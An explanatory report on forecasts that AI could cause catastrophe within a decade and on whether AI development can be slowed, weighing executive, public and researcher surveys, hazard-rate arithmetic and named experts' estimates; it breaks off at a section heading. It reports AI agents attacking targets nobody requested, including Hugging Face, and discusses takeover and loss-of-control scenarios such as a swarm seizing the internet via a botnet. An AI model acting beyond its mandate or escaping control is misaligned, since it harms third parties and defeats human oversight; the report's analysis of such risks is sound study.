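# How soon AI could cause a catastrophe, and whether AI research can be slowed

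## What the two claims say

Two claims about artificial intelligence (AI) recur in public debate in 2026. The first is that AI could cause a catastrophe, up to the death of every human being, within about five to ten years, a range that a Yale survey of chief executives also used. The second is that nobody can slow AI research down, because any company or country that stops will lose its place to a rival. In this report, "the short-horizon claim" means the first and "the competition claim" means the second. A forecast's horizon is the period within which the forecaster says an event could happen.

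A small group of companies does this research. OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google DeepMind, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and several Chinese firms compete to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Much of the alarm comes from people who work or used to work at these companies.

Their worry became a mainstream public position on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey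 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement gives no date or probability, so someone who thought extinction was unlikely and a century away could have signed it in good conscience.

By September 2026, people were attaching dates to their warnings about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", a remark widely reported, including in TechRadar's *5 things you need to know about the big AI 'slowdown' battle*. In a report for the American broadcaster Scripps News, *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Brown (2026) similarly said that people in the industry think AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade". Amodei, Altman and Musk then called for slower development, and the competition claim soon resurfaced. Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down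 the development of AI?* (2026) listed competition, a reluctant US government and geopolitics as obstacles.

### How the claims relate

Neither claim implies the other. Amodei thinks the danger is serious and the pace can be adjusted. Someone else could think the danger is remote and the race cannot be stopped, or accept both claims and despair. Sasha Luccioni, who founded the group Sustainable AI, rejects the premise of the debate. She says in MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* that she worries about corporate greed, not existential risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, does not trust Amodei to set the pace, but insists that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what companies find profitable.

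But people often use the competition claim to dismiss any response to the short-horizon claim. When one person warns of disaster, another answers that China will not stop. President Trump's reply to the September warnings, as MyJoyOnline reported it, was "Whoever wins AI, wins." Competition may be a reason to develop AI quickly, but it is not evidence about how dangerous the resulting AI would be. If anything, a race that nobody can slow would make a real danger worse.

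The dismissal also assumes that slowing down is the only possible response. Even if nobody could delay AI at all, developers could still test their models, admit outside inspectors and build defences against misuse, and governments could require all of this.

### The terms

In this debate, a catastrophe is an event that kills or permanently disempowers a large part of humanity. Extinction, the death of all humans, is one kind of catastrophe, so a person's probability for catastrophe can't be lower than their probability for extinction. Some writers switch between the two terms within a paragraph.

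Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Official definitions differ over how severe the loss must be. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires only that humans lose "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses a stricter definition, in which the systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An AI program that its developer could not switch off for an afternoon might meet the European definition but would fall well short of the stricter one. Even a permanent loss of control need not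 mean extinction, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that such cases would vary in severity.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work, but the term has no universal definition, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) distinguishes weak AGI, which performs tasks at the level of an average human, from full AGI, which handles roughly all human intellectual tasks on its own at expert level or beyond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes an even stricter standard, under which the system must equal or beat the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills. Two forecasters who expect the same machines in the same years can therefore publish very different dates for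 AGI.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes a widely used definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains".

Many people expect to get from one to the other through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this was starting to happen across the industry. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that it could accelerate progress dramatically before 2030, but thought it also plausible that progress would continue at its current rate, slow or level off.

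A pause is a temporary stop to some or all training or deployment of frontier models. Pacing means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. A moratorium is a binding halt on several developers at once. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and in the same paragraph asks the industry to slow down. These positions are consistent, because it may be possible to slow AI even if nobody can stop it.

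### What a figure means

"Could" means only that an event is possible, whether its chance is 1% or 60%, while "will" means that the speaker expects it. Coxon's sentence uses "could" with a date, gives no probability, and describes what other people believe. Headlines can make this even less clear. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* attributed that figure, for the next ten years, to an Anthropic safety researcher. Read literally, it is a 10% chance that AI becomes able to kill everyone, which is a much weaker claim than a 10% chance that it does. The stronger reading is probably right, since Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) described Hinton's 10% risk of human extinction as an echo of what appears to be the same remark.

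Hinton's own figure, in that account, had no date. In Semafor, Paul Christiano, a long-standing AI safety researcher, described a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term". He gave a rough date but no number, so nobody can average these statements or even rank them.

Where a forecaster does give a probability by a date, the useful tool for unpacking it is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Take a hazard of 1% a year. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99, and the chance of getting through ten in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.904. The chance that the event happens at some point in the decade is the remainder:

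1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%.

A 1% chance each year adds up to a little under 10% over ten years, because a later year counts only if the event hasn't already happened. So "about 1% a year" and "10% within ten years" are nearly the same forecast, though the second sounds more dramatic.

A yearly risk and a ten-year risk are equivalent only if the hazard stays constant. A constant hazard of 1% a year gives a 9.6% chance of catastrophe over a decade and 4.9% over the first five years. A hazard of zero for five years and then 2% a year for the next five also gives 9.6% over the decade, but no chance of catastrophe in the first five years. Anyone who thinks the danger grows with AI's capability will expect the hazard to rise, and so cannot estimate the five-year risk by halving the ten-year risk.

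A median date is the date by which a forecaster thinks an event is as likely as not to have happened. If the chance is a steady 1% a year, that date is about 69 years away. The same forecaster can therefore report almost a 10% chance by 2036 and a median near 2095, and an editor can put either in the headline. An event that may never happen may have no median date. For example, someone who puts the total chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% has no median date for one, because the probability never reaches 50%. Forecasters can more easily give a median date for AGI, because many of them expect it to arrive eventually, but that date doesn't tell us when a catastrophe is likely.

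Forecasts also differ in what they assume. A conditional forecast holds only under a stated condition, such as "if nobody slows down", while an unconditional one weighs all the ways things might go. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% without a slowdown and 5% with one, and the two courses are equally likely. The unconditional chance is then the average, 12.5%. The three figures don't conflict, because each rests on a different assumption. Amodei objects to describing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The competition claim affects the short-horizon claim here, because if nobody could slow down, the unconditional chance in the example would also be 20%.

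The date when capable AI arrives is also different from the date when it does harm. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reflecting on this in September, Amodei worried that a similar swarm might, within 6–12 months, be able to seize the whole internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He expected the damage to grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails. His 6–12 months is an estimate of when such an attack might become possible, not a forecast that it will happen, and the loss he describes is economic and below the threshold of a catastrophe.

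Estimating the risk of catastrophe also requires the probability that sufficiently capable AI causes one once it exists. If such AI has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years and, once it exists, a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within the same ten years, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is 6%. These numbers are also invented. People who agree on the first probability often disagree widely on the second.

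### Four meanings of "cannot slow down"

The competition claim is false if taken literally. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* observed that the leading companies could, in theory, slow the progress of their models at any time. People who say "cannot" mean one of four other things, and different evidence would count against each.

They may mean that no developer wants to slow down. AP pointed to profit and to the record stock-market listings that Anthropic and OpenAI have been working towards, though OpenAI has put off its own for this year. This is a claim about motives, which can change. Three of the best-known chief executives now say they favour a slower pace. Others do not, and Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, found that some leaders resented the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

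Or they may mean that a developer that slows down alone will be left behind, because the others will not pause. The reporter at MyJoyOnline heard this from everyone in the industry. Ed Zitron, who is sceptical of the whole idea, told the same reporter that a company which stopped training would see its products "captured in amber" while Chinese developers distilled them by training their own models on the outputs. A developer in this position may sincerely want to slow down, and would if the others did. The obstacle is real, but it is a reason for developers to slow down together.

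A joint slowdown requires rivals to agree, and many people think they cannot. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told AP that the necessary coordination across companies and countries was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought such coordination could be harder to achieve than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. According to TechRadar, Chinese authorities called the American proposals fearmongering and a Cold War move to keep the United States ahead. These objections are mainly about governments. A few American companies might still reach an agreement among themselves if Washington and Beijing did not, but they would face a different obstacle, competition law. Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support for that reason.

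Finally, people may mean that an agreement would be unenforceable because a developer could keep training in secret. Amodei's answer is to place outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its commitments. But Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told AP that such audits remain "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" until companies make their commitments firm and public. Wachter suggested that governments could limit the electricity and water that reach the data centres, an approach that depends less on the companies' candour.

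## What surveys of executives, the public and researchers found

### The Yale poll of chief executives

The best-known source of "five to ten years" is a poll that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale management professor, took at an online summit for chief executives in June 2023, about two weeks after the *Statement on AI Risk*. Egan reported the results for CNN in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*. Of 119 chief executives, 34% said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8% (nine or ten people) said it could do so in five. The remaining 58% said this could never happen and that they were "not worried". The 42% in CNN's headline combines the first two groups.

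The three shares add up to 100%, so no executive was recorded as thinking AI might destroy humanity in thirty years, or as having no idea. Apparently the only options were dates within ten years and "never". If so, the range "five to ten years" came from the survey's options, and executives who thought the danger was real but more distant had to choose ten years or never.

The wording was also weak. Egan wrote that the executives thought AI "has the potential to" destroy humanity, which claims no more than the "could" in CNN's headline. Fortune's headline, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), also used "could" but added that the executives "fear" the outcome. Headlines about a later poll of the public used the stronger "will".

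Sonnenfeld also asked the executives whether people overstate the potential catastrophe, and 42% said yes and 58% said no. But 58% had also said that AI could never destroy humanity, so if all 119 answered both questions, at least 16% said both that it could never happen and that people were not overstating the danger. Perhaps they had a smaller catastrophe in mind or answered quickly. Either way, the 42% who gave a date should not be counted as a group of firm believers.

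Taylor noted that the summit was invitation-only. The respondents ran companies such as Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom, along with firms in pharmaceuticals, media and manufacturing. Their answers are decent evidence that worry about AI had spread well beyond the AI industry by mid-2023. They aren't evidence of what chief executives in general believed, because the respondents were only those people Sonnenfeld invited who chose to attend and answer. Running a company in an industry such as soft drinks also doesn't give an executive special knowledge of when AI might kill people.

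### What the public expects

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo and had them rate several statements about AI. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports that 53% rated the statement "AI will destroy humanity" as "somewhat likely" or "very likely". In the headline, this became most Americans thinking that AI "will destroy humanity one day". The word "will" came from the poll, but the headline omitted "somewhat likely", and "one day" was accurate only because the poll's statement had no date.

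Other answers in the same poll suggest that people readily agreed with the statements they were given. 61% thought it likely that AI "will never surpass human intelligence", and 63% thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it, so at least 24% called both likely. The two statements don't contradict each other, since a machine might escape control without being more intelligent than people, but few people would be expected to believe both. Some respondents may have ticked "somewhat likely" without having considered the question before.

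The polling company Public First used a finer scale in a survey for Politico on 13–15 September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace. According to Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian summary of the American results, 17% of 2,100 adults said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups make up the 63% in the headline, and the moderate group is the largest of the three. Public First asked the same questions of more than 2,000 people in each of five other countries. Across all six countries, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. Neither YouGov nor Public First appears to have specified a date for the destruction of humanity.

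Some pollsters do specify a period, but they ask about something much broader than catastrophe. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* describes a survey of 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, in which 42% expected AI's effect on the United States over the next ten years to be negative and 17% expected it to be positive. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that 40% expected a negative effect on society over twenty years and 16% a positive one. These answers may have little to do with extinction. Respondents to the Annenberg survey were also pessimistic about AI's effect on mental health and household utility bills, so the 42% may include people who were thinking of harms like higher electricity prices.

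Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published the survey. Half of respondents thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. This forecast is conditional, and "significant harm" includes harm short of catastrophe. The pollsters asked when expert-level and superhuman AI would arrive, but not when harm would occur.

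Among older polls, one published in 2019 by GovAI, a research group on AI policy, comes closest to asking the public "how soon". GovAI's *Appendix B* lists the questions. Respondents first read that a "global risk" was an event that could significantly harm at least one in ten people worldwide. They then rated the likelihood of several such risks within the next ten years. For AI causing "widespread harm to humans, the economy, and the environment", 573 people gave an answer. About 28% put the chance above 60%, and another 28% put it below 20%. The average is about 44% if each answer counts as the middle of its range and the "don't knows" are left out.

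Respondents gave alarming numbers for nearly everything on the list, not just AI. Of those asked, 62% put the chance of large-scale cyberattacks above 60%, while AI had the second-smallest share of such answers, after synthetic biology. Most people were also thinking of something milder than the end of the world. When GovAI asked how large the damage from AI would be if it happened, the most common answer was "moderate", and 15% chose "catastrophic".

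None of these polls asked the public how soon AI might destroy humanity. Many people find the idea believable, but we can't tell from the polls whether they expect it in their own lifetimes.

### Whether people want to slow down

Pollsters have asked about slowing AI more often than about when it might cause a disaster. In the United States, far more people favour a slowdown than oppose one, though the share in favour varies with the question asked.

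Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Public First asked people whether AI was already good enough and further development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue for "significant benefits". In the United States, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in the United Kingdom.

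The following week, Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 American adults whether slowing AI development would be a good thing. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55% said it would be good and 13% bad, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. An AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% wanted it faster, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*.

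The highest figure came from a question about legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed to halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator could set rules, and to ban superintelligence outright. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the proposal and 25% opposed it. Even among Republicans, 63% were in favour. Some voters may have accepted the pause because they liked the regulator or the ban, so 68% probably overestimates support for a pause alone.

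All of these polls took place in September 2026, while the warnings were in the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed reports of AI companies calling for a slowdown. But the news can't explain all of the support, because Bryson Gillette had found similar support a year earlier. Just under two-thirds of that sample backed an immediate pause until developers could prove safety. On superhuman AI, 64% wanted developers never to build it or to build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe, including 30% who chose "never". Those respondents had first read a description of superhuman AI and the argument over it, including a line that it might follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which might have affected their answers.

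The public also seems to care less about the race than the competition claim suggests. Reuters and Ipsos found that 73% thought safe and responsible development mattered more for the United States than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first. In the AP-NORC poll, 45% worried about losing the technological race, though 63% of Republicans did. These preferences suggest that an American politician who proposed a slowdown would have voters to appeal to, but they don't show that China or anyone else would slow down too.

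### What AI researchers say

AI researchers should know more than chief executives or voters. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the third survey, from October 2023, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. One question was how likely future progress in AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers to this wording.

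The researchers tried four versions of the question. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each person who finished the survey answered two of them, and the median was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, which asked about humans' inability to control future AI systems. Strictly speaking, a higher median for that version is incoherent, because extinction through loss of control is only one kind of extinction through AI. Mentioning control apparently made the danger easier to picture. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome at least a 10% chance.

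One version of the question covered the next 100 years and the others had no time limit, so none measured the risk over five or ten years. A researcher who gives a 5% chance of extinction at any point in the future might put almost all of it after 2050, so these figures alone don't support the short-horizon claim.

In September 2026, AI Impacts published its fourth survey of researchers' views on the pace of AI progress and its consequences (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). It had collected the answers more than 18 months earlier, in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction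 question had risen to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

The median doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median jumped because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move it from one popular answer to the next. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%. Had that share been 49%, the median would have dropped to the next answer below 10%, quite possibly 5%.

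Campaigners have cited the new figure. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, told TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, that the median view among the researchers was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all" if people keep building it. Scher gave the right number for the latest survey but misdescribed what it measured. In December 2024 the median researcher who replied gave a 10% chance that AI would, at some unspecified time, either wipe out humanity or leave it alive but permanently disempowered. The answers don't show how much of that 10% is extinction.

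Journalists had made similar mistakes with the 2023 survey. Gizmodo's headline, "Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction", left out disempowerment, and IFLScience called the 5% a mean when the mean was more than three times as high.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that AI Impacts' framing inflates the danger. The criticism has some merit, because a question about extinction makes people think about it. Researchers rarely mention extinction first when they describe their worries in their own words. In RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team coded thousands of such answers by hand and found the concerns "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than talk of extinction suggests. Portfolio mentions an open question to more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named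 existential risk as their main concern. But these answers are a poor guide to the probabilities researchers would give, because someone can worry mostly about disinformation and still think there is a 10% chance of extinction.

AI Impacts' own respondents fit this pattern. For the next thirty years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making false information easier to spread, while 46% had that level of concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals. They were also less keen on slowing AI progress than the public was. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster progress worldwide, 34% chose slower progress and 29% chose the current pace.

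### Expert surveys with a deadline

Two recent surveys did give experts a five-year period, but they defined the harm more loosely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 under business as usual. With practical countermeasures, five risks still exceeded 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, unemployment and inequality, and the concentration of power.

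The study counted outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as "catastrophic". A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide. The botnet that Amodei worried about in September would do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so it would meet the financial threshold even if it killed no one. The study therefore offers serious support for expecting grave harm by 2030, but hardly any for expecting an event that kills a large part of humanity.

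In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible, while 7.8% found it not at all plausible. Finding a risk plausible is a weaker claim than predicting harm. Almost half of the researchers expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

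### Specialists against superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a stricter definition and fixed dates. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict, ran it between June and October 2022 with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on earlier forecasting questions, and the rest were specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams, read other teams' reasoning and argued. There were prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

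In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing one by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Their median estimates for AI causing human extinction by 2100 were 3% and about 0.4%, respectively. Both groups put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 below 1%.

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between superforecasters and specialists, perhaps because each group had reason to doubt the other's judgement. Many superforecasters thought that specialists had chosen their field because they were already worried. Specialists could answer that a good record on elections and wars is weak evidence of skill at forecasting an unprecedented technology. Both objections are reasonable, and there has been no AI catastrophe to help show which group judges the risk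 better. The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, so its figures are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

### What distorts the answers

Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its fourth survey replied. This doesn't bias the results if the other nine hold similar views, but nobody can be sure that they do. If researchers who give at least a 10% chance of disaster were twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51% of respondents who gave that answer would correspond to about 34% of everyone invited, and the true median would be below 10%. If they were half as likely to reply, the share would be about 68%. Grace and colleagues tested for this kind of bias in 2023 by comparing how readily different groups responded. That helps with traits researchers can look up, such as seniority, but not with private opinions about extinction. Dropping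 out partway is a smaller concern, since 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the final page.

Survey results also depend on who is invited. Portfolio notes that the fourth survey probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about AI's potential. Before a public event at Harvard about existential risk, the organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' question. The median answer fell in the range 40–60%, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed in 2023. The Harvard version also asked about AI that develops "unimpeded", but the answers probably differed mainly because people who attend such an event are already worried.

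Dates on a questionnaire can shape the answers through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. An executive who sees "five years" and "ten years" may take them as the range that sensible people consider. Wording also makes a large difference, even when no dates are offered. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, researchers estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation would be automated. The two questions sound nearly alike, but the even-odds date was 56 years earlier for the first.

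Very small probabilities are hard to express on most questionnaires. The lowest box in GovAI's poll was "less than 5%", which the researchers coded as 2.5%. A respondent who thought the chance was one in a million had to tick the same box as one who thought it was one in thirty. This matters more for extinction than for ordinary risks, because even a 0.1% chance of extinction would be a serious risk to everyone alive. People who answer in free text also tend to choose 1%, 5% and 10%, and some write 5% to mean "unlikely".

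Extreme opinions hardly affect the median, which is the middle answer, but a few very worried people can pull up the mean, which is the average. If nine researchers say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The 2023 answers followed roughly this pattern. The median better describes a typical researcher's view. Someone who considers every respondent equally likely to be right and wants to combine their answers into a single probability should use the mean, even though a few careless answers of 100% would inflate it.

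### The surveys side by side

| Survey | Event asked about | Period | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale summit, June 2023, from Egan | AI has the potential to destroy humanity | 5 or 10 years | 119 chief executives | 8% five years, 34% ten years, 58% never |
| GovAI, published 2019 | AI causes widespread harm | 10 years | 573 US adults | 28% gave a chance above 60% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025, from Android Central | "AI will destroy humanity" | None | 1,770 US adults | 53% somewhat or very likely |
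| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Significant harm to humanity if AI lacks proper safeguards | None | 2,000 US adults | Half said very likely |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, early 2026 | AI's overall effect on the US | 10 years | 1,330 US citizens | 42% negative, 17% positive |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | AI's overall effect on society | 20 years | US adults | 40% negative, 16% positive |
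| Politico/Public First, September 2026, from Kommersant | AI destroys humanity | None | 2,100 US adults | 63% see at least a moderate risk |
| AI Impacts, 2023, from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 1,321 AI researchers | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, from Portfolio | The same | None | AI researchers, from 1,580 in the survey | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
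| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | Outcomes such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for each of 24 risks | 5 years | 272 experts | Above 10% for 18 risks, without new countermeasures |
| Cybernews, October 2026, from Playtech | Self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity | 5 years | 103 AI researchers | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible |
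| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 169 specialists and superforecasters | Median 12% for AI specialists, about 2% for superforecasters |

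## What named researchers and executives predict, and how such predictions can be checked

Most people who answer a survey about AI give a number without reasons. A smaller number of people have made estimates under their own names and defended them in public. Each chooses which event to predict, over what period and under what conditions.

### Paul Christiano's numbers

Paul Christiano helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, and until 2026 he was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. On 9 September 2026 he announced that he was joining the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano (2026) put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. Semafor quoted his warning of a "meaningful risk" but not these numbers. A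 constant 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years. To reach 15%, the second and third years must average about 6%, so Christiano expected the annual risk to rise.

Christiano was blunter in November, when he gave three public lectures in Toronto. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) provides the text. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. His definition doesn't require deaths, but he thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

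Christiano did not put a number on "high", and said that no model or set of comparable past events could supply one. He thought the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he did not expect them to do that, so he hoped the chance was much lower. But he also said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. Taken literally, this means an AI accident had at least about a one-in-five chance of killing a typical listener, since it would have to overtake cancer, which causes roughly a quarter of deaths in Canada.

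On 16 November, in *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked Christiano for a figure. Christiano said the risk of a takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more definite than Christiano's answer. His September figure of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% by ratio, since 4% is four times 1% and 10% is only 2.5 times 4%.

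He has become more worried since September, though. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he raised his estimate of the chance of sustained acceleration in AI progress from a half to about two-thirds. It is unclear from his words whether his estimate of the one-year risk rose from 4% to 5% or to 15%.

### Other people who give high figures

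Geoffrey Hinton introduced Christiano in Toronto and found the lectures frightening. Hinton had been telling audiences that AI might become smarter than people within ten years. In Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), Hinton says that Christiano thinks "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months", and that he planned to tell the European Union's leaders in Dublin that Friday. The 18 months probably came from Christiano's second lecture. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes Christiano there on a "material risk even within the next six to 18 months". In these remarks, Hinton described Christiano's estimate without saying that he had adopted it, although a post on X claimed that Christiano had convinced him.

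Hinton's own figures for the risk cover longer periods. Fortune (2026) reports that he puts the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%, a range he gave on BBC radio in December 2024. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he sees a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. News outlets often repeat the 10% to 20% range without mentioning the 30-year period, as Common Dreams did. Hinton calls such numbers "gut feelings".

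In September, Hinton called a 10% risk of extinction "a not unreasonable estimate". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, gave a similar figure in response to Coxon's resignation. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post, in which he wrote that AI could kill all humans and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that this is not an official Anthropic estimate. It also reports that Hubinger later said the risk from current models was low, so nearly all of his 10% must come from models that don't exist yet.

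Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is much more pessimistic. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. He thinks people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, though the deaths could come later. He doesn't claim the figure is precise, and says it reflects how many basic questions about AI remain unresolved. In June he had told Reed (2026), an interviewer for the 80,000 Hours podcast, that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years but might take 10 to 20.

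Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. Fortune interprets this as a risk to human existence, but the phrase could also cover a permanent dictatorship, and the estimate doesn't specify a date. The estimate is somewhat at odds with his later objection to treating the risk as a roll of the dice, unless the 25% is partly a guess about what people will choose to do.

Nikola Jurkovic, an AI researcher, estimates a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 if nobody slows development.

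### People who expect later dates or no danger

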